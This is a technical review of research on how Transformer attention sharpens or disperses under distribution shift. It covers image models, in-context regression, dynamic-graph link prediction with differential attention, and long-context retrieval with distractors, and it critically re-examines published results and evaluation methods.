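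In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared attention entropy on clean and corrupted versions of the same images in ViT-B/16, a standard image classifier. They describe attention on both blurred and noisy images as more concentrated in the early layers and more spread out in the later layers than on the clean ones.

The paper's discussion of blur is inconsistent about the sign of the difference. A high value means higher entropy on the blurred image in one place and lower entropy in another. If the sign were reversed, attention would flatten in early layers and sharpen in later ones. In either case, the effect changes direction with depth, so an average over the whole model could hide it.

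If the first description is right, the later layers flattened after early layers that were sharper than usual. That doesn't fit a simple account in which early layers flatten and pass uniform inputs to later ones. But Gao and colleagues average over all heads and patches, so a few flattened early heads could still matter. They also don't measure how much weight falls on the patches that show the object.

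Their fine-tuning results are another reason for caution, because models can become more accurate on corrupted images without a matching change in how widely they spread their attention. Training on blurred images raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9 percent to as much as 75.3 percent, and attention entropy also changed. Training on noisy images improved accuracy on noisy images but appears to have changed attention less.

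*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) tests more directly whether stable attention makes a model robust. Ponnock trained small vision Transformers, the students, to copy a pretrained teacher's attention weights while learning everything else from scratch. The students' attention closely matched the teacher's, with an average entropy of 3.61 against 3.60. It also changed less under image corruption than the attention of models fine-tuned from the teacher's parameters.

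Despite this, the copying models initially kept less of their accuracy on sketches, artwork and other unfamiliar pictures. Training them for the full schedule brought the difference below a threshold of 0.01 in two of three runs, while their attention stayed practically the same. Something other than the attention weights therefore improved their robustness, and Ponnock suggests it was the features. He also added a penalty that made different patches attend to different places, which had no detectable effect on robustness. But the penalty didn't change the entropy of individual rows, so this part of the study doesn't test dispersion.

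Unfamiliar content can also stand out. *AttEntropy* (2022) computes the entropy of each patch's attention in Transformers that divide an image into labeled regions. Attention between patches in these models depends on how similar they look and how close together they are. Patches on small objects have low entropy, perhaps because few other patches resemble them. An object that never appeared in training could produce concentrated attention for the same reason. However, comparing patches within one image doesn't show whether entropy rises or falls when the whole image is unfamiliar.

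A change in resolution is harder to interpret because it alters the number of patches as well as their content. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, enlarging an image from 224 to 448 pixels on each side increases the number of patches from 196 to 784. If the scores kept the same distribution, the extra tokens alone would raise the entropy by ln 4, or about 1.39. Each patch would also show a smaller part of the object, which could widen or narrow the gaps between scores. A study of resolution would need to remove the effect of token count, for instance by comparing ln n − H, before attributing any change to score contrast.

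### In-context regression, where attention sharpens

In-context learning means solving a new task from examples in the input, without changing the model's parameters. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, studied it using polynomials. Each input lists pairs of a number x and the value g(x) of an unknown polynomial, followed by a new x for which the model has to predict g(x). The examples contain no noise, so ordinary least-squares regression finds the exact answer when given enough examples.

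Separate 12-layer Transformers were trained from scratch for polynomials of degree 1 to 6, on up to 41 points per input. The training inputs and coefficients came from the range −1 to 1. On new polynomials from this range, the straight-line model had a mean squared error of 0.000009. When the coefficients came from −3 to 3, the error rose to 0.62, and from −10 to 10 it reached 27.1. Part of this increase reflects the larger target values. Relative to the size of the targets, the error at −10 to 10 was 0.65, where 1 is the error from always predicting zero.

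Naim and colleagues moved the new x outside the training range and left the examples unchanged. The gap between the two highest attention scores grew sharply. When x came from the range −9 to 9, the effective number of tokens used by the average first-layer head, computed from squared weights (Rényi entropy with α = 2), fell to about 1.8.

They derive a possible explanation from a simplified layer. Without layer normalization or position vectors, the score between the new input x and an earlier number x_j is proportional to x·x_j. Making x nine times as large therefore multiplies every gap between the earlier numbers' scores by nine, which has the same effect as dividing the softmax temperature by nine. A gap of 0.5 becomes 4.5, and the ratio between the two attention weights rises from 1.6 to 90.

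For very large x, a head in this simplified layer attends either to x or to the most extreme earlier number, depending on the sign of a learned constant. If that constant is zero, attention stays uniform. In a full Transformer, layer normalization keeps the scores from growing without limit, but x can still dominate the direction of the query vector.

If concentrated attention caused the errors, flattening it might fix them. Naim and colleagues raised the temperature of the trained models and also trained new models with temperature-scaled softmax or other kinds of attention. The table gives the mean squared error for straight lines for each range of test coefficients.

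| Model | −1 to 1 | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.1 |
| Temperature raised to 2 after training | 0.0002 | 0.64 | 4.20 | 30.0 |
| Temperature raised to 5 after training | 0.01 | 0.87 | 4.90 | 32.0 |
| Practically equal weights after training | 0.27 | 2.93 | 8.93 | 40.8 |
| Trained with temperature-scaled softmax | 0.000007 | 0.83 | 4.81 | 30.4 |
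| Trained with linear attention (no softmax) | 0.000009 | 0.53 | 3.47 | 29.7 |
| Trained with sparsemax (allows zero weights) | 0.0001 | 0.68 | 4.57 | 32.9 |
| No attention, examples averaged | 0.00007 | 2.27 | 7.77 | 41.9 |
| Transformer with built-in regression | 0.0007 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

A temperature of 2 made little difference outside the training range, and stronger smoothing made the errors larger. Models trained with the altered softmax did no better. The failure also appeared with linear attention and in a network without attention, which averages a learned summary of the examples. Only the model with a regression procedure built into its design stayed accurate.

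Naim and colleagues conclude that attention concentration is one of two bottlenecks, along with the final layer normalization, which limits how large a prediction can be. Removing that normalization and retraining didn't help, and the error was 36.0 for the widest range of coefficients. They have direct evidence that attention concentrates under shift, but weaker evidence that this causes the errors, since the same failure occurs in networks without softmax attention. A simpler explanation is that all these networks learned a rule that fits only the range they trained on. Consistent with this, training on inputs and coefficients from −5 to 5 reduced the error for coefficients in that range from 4.29 to 0.03.

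The concentration measurements move the new x outside the training range, while the smoothing tests enlarge the coefficients and leave x unchanged, so smoothing might still help when x itself is unfamiliar. An unfamiliar x doesn't have to be large to cause errors, since a model trained on inputs from 0 to 1 also failed on inputs from −1 to 0.

### Why training can make attention sharper than the task requires

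A model may rely on very few tokens even before any shift. The proof by Varre and colleagues that training can drive softmax towards a single token rests on a feedback loop between scores and values. In their simplified model, let u_i be how strongly token i's value pushes the output towards the correct answer. With the logistic loss, training changes the scores and these pushes at the rates

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = \gamma\,a_i\,(u_i - \bar{u}), \qquad \frac{du_i}{dt} = \gamma\,B\,a_i$$

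where ū is the attention-weighted average of the pushes, γ is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer, and B is a positive constant.

Tokens with an above-average push gain score, and the others lose it. A higher score gives a token more weight, which makes its push grow faster and raises its score further. If all the scores start equal, the token whose value happened to be most useful at the random start ends up with the highest score, even if others could have become equally useful. This feedback loop depends on the softmax weights having a fixed total, which is the source of ū in the equation. Varre and colleagues did not observe the same effect with sigmoid attention.

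The more slowly the error disappears during training, the more attention sharpens. Under the logistic loss, γ shrinks so slowly that its accumulated effect grows without bound, but under the squared loss the error vanishes fast enough that the sharpening stops partway. Even under the logistic loss, the accumulated effect grows only with the logarithm of training time, so the proof doesn't imply that a real model gets close to the limit. The proof also assumes that the scores and values can change freely, whereas in a Transformer both come from matrices shared by all inputs.

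Such sharp attention does no harm on familiar inputs, but it removes the protection that comes from spreading weight over several tokens. Suppose each of ten tokens independently indicates the right class. With equal weights, replacing one with a token from another class leaves 0.9 of the weight on correct evidence. If one token has a weight of 0.91 and the others have 0.01 each, replacing the dominant token leaves only 0.09, assuming the replacement receives the same weight.

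This weakness explains why Varre and colleagues could often reverse a one-head model's prediction by changing one token. Dispersion doesn't cause such an error. The score gaps can stay just as large, and flatter attention would have made the prediction harder to reverse. However, the test shows a worst case, because the researchers searched for the most damaging replacement, while natural shifts aren't chosen to cause damage. The effect was also weaker in larger models.

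### Which shifts flatten attention and which sharpen it

At a fixed number of tokens, the measurements so far give no single direction:

| Shift | Change in attention | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Passages encoded separately | Flatter | Entropy, average size of scores, key lengths |
| Blurred or noisy images | Opposite changes in early and later layers | Entropy |
| New input outside the training range in regression | Sharper | Gap between the two highest scores, effective number of tokens |

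The lengths of queries and keys may explain part of the difference between the language and regression results. Separate encoding makes the keys shorter, which tends to reduce the gaps between scores. A large number in a regression prompt can widen the gaps by making the query longer, which scales up its scores with every earlier number. A shift can also change the gaps by changing the vectors' directions but not their lengths, so measuring lengths alone would miss it.

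None of these three studies measures the score gap between independently chosen important tokens and their competitors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues could have measured it for their planted facts, whose positions are known. The regression task has no single correct small set of examples to attend to, since any sufficient number of exact points determines the polynomial. So there is evidence that unfamiliar inputs can change how sharp attention is, but little evidence on whether they weaken the score contrast that matters for retrieval.

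The experiments also leave out several common shifts, including text on a new topic or in an unfamiliar style with length held fixed, and familiar words in a more deeply nested structure. How image resolution affects score gaps also remains open. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues proposed that weaker contrast causes dispersion when data drifts over time, and their work on dynamic graphs compares attention with tokens chosen by a separate rule.

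## A test case: graphs that drift over time

A dynamic graph records who interacted with whom and when, such as which senators backed the same bills or which countries traded. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues described attention dispersion as a failure shared by Transformers that learn from such records, and reported large gains from replacing the attention mechanism. Their study uses a separate rule to pick out important tokens and measures how much attention weight falls on them, which the fixed-length experiments on text, images and regression did not do.

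### Link prediction and average precision

*Towards Better Dynamic Graph Learning* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a dynamic graph as a time-ordered list of interactions (u, v, t), where u and v are nodes and t is a timestamp. In link prediction, a model uses the interactions before time t to estimate whether u and v will interact at t. Zhang and colleagues train on the first 70 percent of each record, validate on the next 15 percent and test on the last 15 percent, so the patterns of interaction can change between training and testing.

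The models turn each node's past interactions into tokens. Yu and colleagues' DyGFormer groups successive interactions into patches and attends to the patches from both nodes' histories together. It also counts how often each past partner appears in each history, because two nodes that share more partners are more likely to interact. For example, if node u's partners were a, b, a and node v's were b, b, a, c, a appears twice for u and once for v. Zhang and colleagues also studied TIDFormer, which encodes time by calendar periods, and TCL, which processes the two histories separately before relating them.

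Testing also requires pairs that didn't interact. The usual procedure is to take each real interaction, called a positive, keep u and t, and replace v with a random node. This gives a negative, which the model should score lower than the positive.

Average precision (AP) measures how well the model separates positive pairs from negative ones. To compute it, we rank all pairs from highest to lowest score, calculate the share of positives among the pairs down to each positive, and average these shares. For the order positive, positive, negative, positive, negative, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, so AP is 91.7 percent. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, random guessing gives about 50 percent.

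### Nine datasets and a measure of shift

Four of the nine datasets come from *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction* (Poursafaei, Huang and colleagues, 2022). Can. Parl. links Canadian members of parliament who voted for the same bill, and US Legis. links US senators who sponsored the same bill. UN Trade records food and agricultural trade between countries, and UN Vote links countries that both voted yes in the General Assembly. The other five cover edits on Wikipedia, posts on Reddit, messages between students (UCI), emails at Enron, and students' use of online course material (MOOC).

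Zhang and colleagues measure the shift between the training and test periods with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It compares two samples using a similarity function k:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here x and x' are feature vectors from the training period, and y and y' are feature vectors from the test period. A trained DyGFormer computes all of them. MMD is zero when vectors from different periods are as similar, on average, as vectors from the same period.

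| Dataset | Nodes | Interactions | Time steps | MMD | DyGFormer's AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 10,984 | 672,447 | 669,065 | 0.257 | 98.8 |
| Wikipedia | 9,227 | 157,474 | 152,757 | 0.271 | 98.8 |
| UCI | 1,899 | 59,835 | 58,911 | 0.340 | 95.5 |
| MOOC | 7,144 | 411,749 | 345,600 | 0.355 | 86.5 |
| Can. Parl. | 734 | 74,478 | 14 | 0.372 | 97.4 |
| Enron | 184 | 125,235 | 22,632 | 0.457 | 91.3 |
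| UN Trade | 255 | 507,497 | 32 | 0.476 | 66.5 |
| US Legis. | 225 | 60,396 | 12 | 0.697 | 71.1 |
| UN Vote | 201 | 1,035,742 | 72 | 0.752 | 55.6 |

Across the nine datasets, the correlation between MMD and AP ranges from −0.81 to −0.93 for the three Transformers, in both the transductive setting, where the nodes appeared in training, and the inductive setting, where they are new. The three models build their input sequences differently but do badly on the same datasets, so Zhang and colleagues suspect attention, which all three use.

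But models without attention have the same difficulty. GraphMixer, which uses simple feedforward layers and averaging, has a correlation of −0.87 in the study's tables, compared with −0.89 for DyGFormer. Even EdgeBank, a method by Poursafaei and colleagues with no learned parameters, has a correlation of −0.67. It predicts an interaction whenever the pair is in its memory of past interactions. The correlation therefore shows that high-MMD datasets are hard for many kinds of model, not specifically for those with attention.

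MMD also leaves large differences in AP unexplained. Enron and UN Trade have almost the same MMD, but DyGFormer's AP is 25 points lower on UN Trade.

The three datasets with the highest MMD also record time coarsely. An average node has at least 45 interactions per time step in US Legis., 124 in UN Trade and 143 in UN Vote. A model that reads a node's 20 most recent interactions will therefore usually get 20 with the same timestamp, so it can't use elapsed time to tell them apart. This was already true during training, so if attention is flat on these datasets, it may have been flat before any shift.

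### Critical nodes

Zhang and colleagues needed a way to choose important tokens without using attention weights. They start with all past partners of u and v, leaving out u and v themselves. A partner is a critical node if it meets at least one of two conditions:

- It has links to several other nodes in the set.
- It has interacted more than once with another node in the set, and both have interacted several times with u or v.

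They then masked the critical nodes in the test inputs. On Wikipedia and Reddit, AP stayed fairly high even without many of these nodes. On UCI, Enron, MOOC and Can. Parl., AP started high but fell sharply as they were removed. On the three most shifted datasets, it started low and fell further. On US Legis., DyGFormer lost 4.2 points more without the critical nodes than without the same number of random nodes.

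The critical nodes therefore carry information that DyGFormer uses. Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that the models have the information they need on shifted data but give it too little weight. A low AP when all critical nodes are present doesn't prove this by itself, because the alliances between senators may have changed. Ruling out that explanation requires another model that does much better with the same inputs.

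Another problem is that the definition of a critical node excludes u and v, so a token that records an earlier interaction between them can never be critical. Such interactions are the only evidence EdgeBank uses, and in many of these graphs the same pairs interact repeatedly. If attention moved from critical nodes to one of these tokens, the attention mass on critical nodes would fall even though the model might be attending to better evidence.

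Critical nodes can also make up a large part of the input. On Enron, standard attention spread its weight over the equivalent of at least 10 equally weighted tokens, and 98 percent of that weight fell on critical nodes, so at least 10 tokens in a typical row must have been critical. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many critical nodes each dataset has, so we can't compare the share of attention these nodes received with the share they would get under equal weights.

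### Replacing standard attention with differential attention

*Differential Transformer* (2024) introduced differential attention for language models. Each head computes two softmax rows from separate queries and keys, multiplies the second by a learned number λ and subtracts it from the first:

$$a_i = a_i^{(1)} - \lambda\,a_i^{(2)}$$

The idea comes from differential amplifiers in electronics, which output the difference between two signals so that noise present in both cancels out. Suppose the first row is 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, the second gives each of the four tokens 0.25, and λ is 0.8. Subtracting λ times the second row from the first leaves 0.2 for the first token and zero for the other three. The weights add up to 1 − λ instead of 1, and some could be negative with other numbers.

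Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention in the three Transformers and kept the input sequences, features and training procedure the same. The gains are unlikely to come from a larger model, since *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) reports that differential attention has as many parameters as standard attention, although it needs more computation and memory.

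They also built their own model, DiffDyG, which encodes u and v separately. For each node, it normally takes 21 tokens as input, one for the node itself and 20 for its most recent partners. On Wikipedia, UCI and Can. Parl., it adds five partners of partners. The table gives the difference in AP between differential and standard attention.

| Model | Average of nine datasets | US Legis. | UN Trade | UN Vote |
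|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyGFormer | +8.3 | +11.0 | +24.3 | +26.4 |
| TIDFormer | +5.7 | +9.7 | +23.3 | +13.4 |
| DiffDyG | +10.5 | +13.0 | +30.9 | +31.5 |

The three most shifted datasets account for 83 percent of DyGFormer's total gain and 91 percent of TIDFormer's. TCL gained only 2.9 points on average, and its total gain across all nine datasets is slightly less than DyGFormer's gain on UN Vote alone.

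Attention isn't the only bottleneck. On Can. Parl., where the shift is moderate, TCL's AP was 68.7 percent with standard attention and 71.3 percent with differential attention. DyGFormer and TIDFormer scored above 97 percent there with standard attention, so the rest of the design mattered far more than the type of attention.

On US Legis., removing differential attention from DiffDyG lowers AP by 13.0 points but AUC-ROC by only 3.2 points, where AUC-ROC is the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative. The difference lies mostly among the pairs the model scores highest, where a few misplaced negatives reduce AP a lot.

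### What happened to the attention weights

Zhang and colleagues predicted that differential attention would lower entropy and put more weight on critical nodes. The table below shows their measurements from the last layer, with standard attention before the arrow and differential attention after it. The fourth column gives the proportion of critical nodes among the 5 percent of tokens with the highest weights. In a row of 21 tokens, that is about one token. The AP values are for DiffDyG without and with differential attention.

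| Dataset | Entropy | Mass on critical nodes | Critical nodes among top tokens | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3.84 → 2.92 | 0.778 → 0.787 | 0.895 → 0.906 | 99.0 → 99.6 |
| Wikipedia | 3.29 → 2.81 | 0.769 → 0.801 | 0.785 → 0.940 | 99.0 → 99.6 |
| UCI | 3.86 → 3.20 | 0.732 → 0.795 | 0.679 → 0.899 | 96.9 → 98.5 |
| MOOC | 3.94 → 2.58 | 0.784 → 0.796 | 0.885 → 0.899 | 88.6 → 97.0 |
| Can. Parl. | 3.62 → 2.77 | 0.787 → 0.819 | 0.822 → 0.884 | 97.4 → 99.6 |
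| Enron | 3.39 → 3.02 | 0.984 → 0.987 | 0.983 → 0.988 | 92.8 → 98.8 |
| UN Trade | 3.92 → 2.87 | 0.745 → 0.971 | 0.847 → 0.971 | 68.1 → 99.0 |
| US Legis. | 2.91 → 2.31 | 0.777 → 0.780 | 0.781 → 0.785 | 74.5 → 87.5 |
| UN Vote | 3.23 → 2.35 | 0.826 → 0.980 | 0.888 → 0.981 | 57.2 → 88.8 |

Both predictions held on all nine datasets. Clipping negative weights may explain part of the fall in entropy. These numbers are weaker evidence for the proposed role of shift.

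Under standard attention, datasets with more shift tend to have lower entropy. Entropy and MMD correlate at −0.64, and US Legis. and UN Vote have the two lowest entropies. Some of this correlation comes from the longer inputs on three datasets. Assuming that the entropies are in bits and every history is full, correcting for the number of tokens weakens it to −0.41. With only nine datasets, either value could be due to chance. The datasets may also differ in how sharp attention needs to be, so this comparison neither supports nor disproves the hypothesis that shift flattens attention.

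The fall in entropy has practically no relationship with MMD (the correlation is −0.06), although Zhang and colleagues write that entropy fell most where the shift was most severe. In their table, it fell most on MOOC, by 1.36, and it fell more on Reddit, the least shifted dataset, than on US Legis. or UN Vote.

The mass on critical nodes fits their account much better on UN Trade and UN Vote, where it rose by 0.23 and 0.15 and AP rose by more than 30 points. We can compare the datasets using the average gap G, defined earlier. Its second term depends only on the numbers of critical and other tokens, which are the same for both kinds of attention, so we can calculate the change in G from the mass alone. If we treat the clipped weights as ordinary softmax weights, G rises by about 2.4 on UN Trade and 2.3 on UN Vote. This is equivalent to multiplying the weight of an average critical token,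 relative to an average other token, by 10 or 11.

On US Legis., differential attention raised AP by 13 points, although G rose by only 0.02 and critical nodes were hardly more common among the top tokens. Extra weight on critical nodes therefore doesn't explain the improvement. The model may have distinguished better among the critical nodes, used tokens that don't meet the definition of critical, or benefited from negative weights.

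Without UN Trade and UN Vote, however, the gain in AP and the gain in critical-node mass correlate negatively, at −0.57 across the remaining seven datasets. UCI gained the most mass of the seven but only 1.6 points of AP, though its starting AP of 96.9 percent left little room for improvement.

Differential attention changed which tokens had the highest weights. On UN Trade, for example, the share of top tokens that were critical nodes rose from 0.85 to 0.97. If critical nodes are the right tokens to attend to, part of the original problem was misranking rather than dispersion.

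### How the choice of negatives changes the results

All the gains so far come from tests with random negatives. *New Perspectives on the Evaluation of Link Prediction Algorithms for Dynamic Graphs* (2023) warns that such negatives are often too easy, because most pairs of nodes are unlikely to interact at any given time. A model can reject many of them just because the two nodes have never interacted.

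Poursafaei and colleagues therefore proposed historical negatives, which are pairs that interacted in the past but don't interact at the time of the test. To reject these, a model has to do more than recognize a familiar pair. As *StreamTab* (2026) points out, knowing that two nodes have interacted is different from predicting that they will do so again. Zhang and colleagues report both kinds of test in their appendix, and the difference is large (AP in percent):

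| Dataset | Negatives | DyGFormer | DiffDyG | EdgeBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Legis. | Random | 71.1 | 87.5 | 58.4 |
| US Legis. | Historical | 85.3 | 86.8 | 63.2 |
| UN Trade | Random | 66.5 | 99.0 | 60.4 |
| UN Trade | Historical | 64.4 | 78.5 | 81.3 |
| UN Vote | Random | 55.6 | 88.8 | 58.5 |
| UN Vote | Historical | 60.8 | 82.7 | 84.9 |

On US Legis., DiffDyG's lead over DyGFormer shrinks from 16.4 points with random negatives to 1.5 with historical negatives, which is less than the standard deviation of 3.9 across DyGFormer's training runs. Both tests use the same real interactions and the same histories for them. If dispersed attention had kept DyGFormer from using those histories, it should have scored low with historical negatives too. Its low score with random negatives must therefore depend at least partly on how it scores the negatives. Across all nine datasets, the correlation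 between DyGFormer's AP and MMD also weakens with historical negatives, from −0.89 to −0.50.

EdgeBank, which uses no training or attention, beats DiffDyG on UN Trade and UN Vote when the negatives are historical. If EdgeBank kept every past pair, it would predict a link for every historical negative, so these scores must come from a version that keeps only pairs of countries that interacted recently.

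DiffDyG does better with inductive negatives. *StreamTab* describes these as historical negatives restricted to pairs that had not interacted before a cutoff date. DiffDyG leads DyGFormer by 5 points on US Legis., 21 on UN Trade and 30 on UN Vote, and beats EdgeBank on all three.

### Random negatives that are real interactions

Random sampling has another problem on dense graphs, because the randomly chosen node may actually have interacted with u at that time. *Dynamic Graph World Modelling* (2026) says the standard procedure, from Yu and colleagues' software library, draws a node uniformly from all destinations and treats it as a negative. Neither that paper nor Zhang and colleagues mention checking whether the node was a real partner.

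On Wikipedia or Reddit such collisions are rare. UN Trade, however, has an average of about 15,900 trade links per year among 255 nodes. This is 24 percent of all possible ordered pairs, so without a check, at least about 24 percent of the negatives would be real trade links. Even a model that knew every link in advance couldn't tell these negatives from the positives. If a fraction c of the negatives are real interactions, the model ranks them at random among the positives, and its AP is about

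$$\frac{1}{1+c}$$

For UN Trade this gives a limit of roughly 80 percent. UN Vote has about 14,400 links per year among 201 nodes, or 36 percent of the ordered pairs, so its limit is roughly 74 percent. These limits are approximations based on averages over all years, but they offer a simple reason why so many models, with and without attention, score poorly on these two datasets.

The limits also make the gains from differential attention hard to interpret. DiffDyG's AP is 99.0 percent on UN Trade and 88.8 percent on UN Vote, and DyGFormer with differential attention reaches 90.7 and 81.9 percent. All four scores are well above the limits. Either the evaluation removed real partners from the negatives, or the models found some other difference between recorded and sampled pairs that has nothing to do with predicting the future. The published description isn't enough to tell which, so the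 two largest gains in the study are uncertain evidence about attention until someone checks.

Historical negatives avoid this problem if the sampler follows *StreamTab*'s definition, which excludes pairs that interact during the time interval the test batch covers. In yearly data, that interval is at least the whole year. DiffDyG's lead over DyGFormer with historical negatives, 14 points on UN Trade and 22 on UN Vote, is therefore more trustworthy. But the two models differ in more than their attention, and Zhang and colleagues removed differential attention only in tests with random negatives. Repeating that experiment with historical negatives would show how much of the lead comes from attention.

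*Temporal Graph Benchmark for Machine Learning on Temporal Graphs* (2023) offers another suitable test. It compares each real interaction with several negatives, half historical and half random, and scores a model by how highly it ranks the true partner.

### Which findings hold up

There is good evidence that replacing standard attention can improve a dynamic-graph Transformer, subject to the question about random negatives. The improvement appears in several architectures and isn't limited to the two UN datasets. On MOOC, where real partners should seldom appear as negatives, differential attention raised DiffDyG's AP from 88.6 to 97.0 percent. However, MOOC is only moderately shifted, so distribution shift isn't needed to explain this gain.

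If the UN Trade scores are valid, we can also reject the objection that the useful relations had simply changed. A model given the same kind of history could predict the later interactions, so the history must still have contained the necessary information.

The mass measurements support a narrower claim than Zhang and colleagues make. On UN Trade and UN Vote, differential attention put much more weight on tokens chosen by an independent rule. On US Legis., one of the two most shifted datasets, it put barely more weight on them. Their own measurements therefore don't fit the claim that dispersion explains all three failures.

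The claim that shift caused the dispersion has the least support. Zhang and colleagues report no score gaps in the main text or the appendix, and they never compare a model's attention in the training period with its attention in the test period. Their tables compare two kinds of attention, or different datasets. The tables would look the same if a head's attention had been equally flat in both periods.

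The DiffDyG paper acknowledges some of these limits. Its analysis is mainly empirical, with no theory of when drift over time makes softmax attention disperse or when differential attention is guaranteed to help. It describes critical nodes as a diagnostic tool and suggests that other definitions might reveal other useful signals. It also leaves larger industrial graphs and most other tasks to future work. The appendix tests whether DiffDyG can classify nodes, but only on Wikipedia and Reddit, the two datasets with the least shift.

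Attention may not be necessary for good performance on dynamic graphs. *Global-Lens Transformers* (2026) replaces it with a component that combines recent interactions according to their order and the time between them, and matches or beats Transformer baselines on six benchmarks. So an improvement after replacing softmax attention doesn't imply that the new mechanism restored sharp focus on a few tokens.

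Researchers could test the missing step without a new model. They could set aside some interactions from the end of the training period, run the trained DyGFormer on these and on the test period, and compare the score gaps and the mass on critical nodes, using histories of the same length. Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that the gaps will be smaller in the test period, and that they will shrink more on US Legis. and UN Vote than on Reddit.

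## Long documents and distractors in language models

When a language model has to find an answer in a longer text, the softmax covers more tokens, some of them may resemble the answer passage, and the answer can be much further from the question. Some experiments vary these factors separately, and some also measure the attention scores inside the model.

### Why the first few hard distractors do the most damage

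*The First Drop of Ink* keeps the input length fixed and varies the contents. Each input contains one passage with the answer, shuffled among distractors of 100 to 150 tokens. Easy distractors repeat a filler sentence about green grass and blue sky. Hard distractors are Wikipedia passages that a keyword search returned for the question, excluding any that contained the answer. The study covers four models with 1 to 80 billion parameters, four question-answering datasets, and inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 200 questions per setting.

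The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's percent accuracy, averaged over the four datasets, as hard distractors replace filler. The last two columns show how much of the total drop comes from the first 10 percent of hard distractors, as measured and as calculated from the attention weights below.

| Tokens | Filler only | 10% hard | All hard | First 10%, measured | First 10%, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
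| 4,000 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 82.1 | 29% | 28% |
| 32,000 | 89.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 | 66% | 69% |
| 128,000 | 86.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 | 76% | 88% |

The first 10 percent of hard distractors cause more than 10 percent of the drop in accuracy, which is the share they would cause if every hard distractor did equal damage. The effect is weaker in the largest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, but still clear. At 128,000 tokens, its average accuracy falls from 94.8 percent with no hard distractors to 87.5 percent with the first 10 percent of them and 78.4 percent with all of them, so the first 10 percent cause 44 percent of the drop.

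The damage comes so early because a hard token adds about 340 times as much to the softmax denominator as an easy token, as described earlier. If 10 percent of the distractor tokens are hard, they contribute 0.1 × 340 = 34 units, and the easy ones contribute 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The hard tokens therefore make up 34/34.9, or 97 percent, of the distractors' total contribution. (The paper uses 0.99 instead of 0.9, which gives the same rounded result.) If only 1 percent were hard, they would still make up 77 percent.

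Let r be the number of distractor tokens per token of the answer passage, p the share of distractors that are hard, and D_e and D_h the score gaps to easy and hard distractors. Ignoring the question and instructions, the mass on the answer passage is

$$m = \frac{1}{1 + r\left[(1-p)\,e^{-D_e} + p\,e^{-D_h}\right]}$$

The published formula effectively treats the answer passage as a single token, which understates its attention mass, so the version here includes the passage's length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap D_e was about 7 to 10 and D_h about 2 to 3. With D_e = 8.33, D_h = 2.5 and an answer passage of 128 tokens among 128,000, the mass is 0.81 when all the distractors are filler. Most of the drop occurs by the time 10 percent of the distractors are hard. The mass is 0.49 at 1 percent, 0.11 at 10 percent and 0.01 when all are hard.

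When 10 percent of the passages are hard, a 4,000-token input has about 3 hard passages and a 128,000-token input has about 100. The formula correctly predicts that the first hard passages matter less in shorter inputs. The close match in the table is partly luck, because accuracy doesn't have to fall in proportion to attention mass and the calculation uses the same gaps at every length.

The measured gaps have limits too. They come from the 1 to 2 percent of heads that gave the answer passage the highest average score on a separate set of questions. Adding the same amount to all of a head's scores would make it more likely to be selected without changing any attention weight. The gaps also compare averages over passages. With about a thousand hard passages in the longest inputs, one of them may well outscore the answer passage even if the average one scores 2.5 lower. Misranking could therefore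 cause some of the errors. A hard distractor could also suggest a plausible wrong answer that the model outputs after attending to both passages. Comparing attention on correctly and incorrectly answered questions would help distinguish these cases, but the study doesn't do this.

The researchers also lowered the temperature of the attention softmax from 1 to 0.9. With the gaps above and 10 percent hard distractors, this should raise the mass on the answer passage from 0.11 to 0.14. Instead, Llama-3.1-8B became less accurate at every share of hard distractors. The researchers attribute this to the model having learned to work at a temperature of 1. The paper describes changing the attention computation as a whole, which would also sharpen heads that need to average many tokens. The result therefore doesn't show what sharpening only the retrieval heads would do.

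### Separating length from competition

The same researchers shortened inputs from 131,000 tokens to 27,000 in two ways. One test began with 80 percent hard distractors and 20 percent random Wikipedia passages, and removed the hard ones. The other began with the opposite mix and removed the random ones. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both until 47,000 tokens remained. At 27,000 tokens, removing the hard distractors worked better, because only 3 percent of the remaining distractors were hard, compared with 97 percent in the other test. The researchers conclude that most of the improvement came from shortening the input.

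This is hard to reconcile with the idea that hard distractors account for nearly all the competition for attention. If they did, cutting the input to 47,000 tokens in the first test should multiply the attention mass on the answer passage by about five, because it removes about four fifths of the hard distractor tokens. In the second test, the mass should hardly change, because all 26,000 or so hard distractor tokens remain. Either random passages compete much more strongly than filler does, or shorter inputs help for another reason. The published gaps compare hard distractors only with filler, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

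The paper's accuracy tables allow a cleaner comparison, between inputs that differ only in their amount of easier text. For example, an input of 32,000 tokens with 80 percent hard distractors has as many hard tokens as one of 128,000 tokens with 20 percent. The accuracies are again averages for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Tokens | Hard share | Accuracy, rest filler | Accuracy, rest random passages |
|---|---|---|---|
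| 32,000 | 80% | 75.1 | 73.6 |
| 64,000 | 40% | 76.3 | 73.4 |
| 128,000 | 20% | 69.5 | 64.5 |

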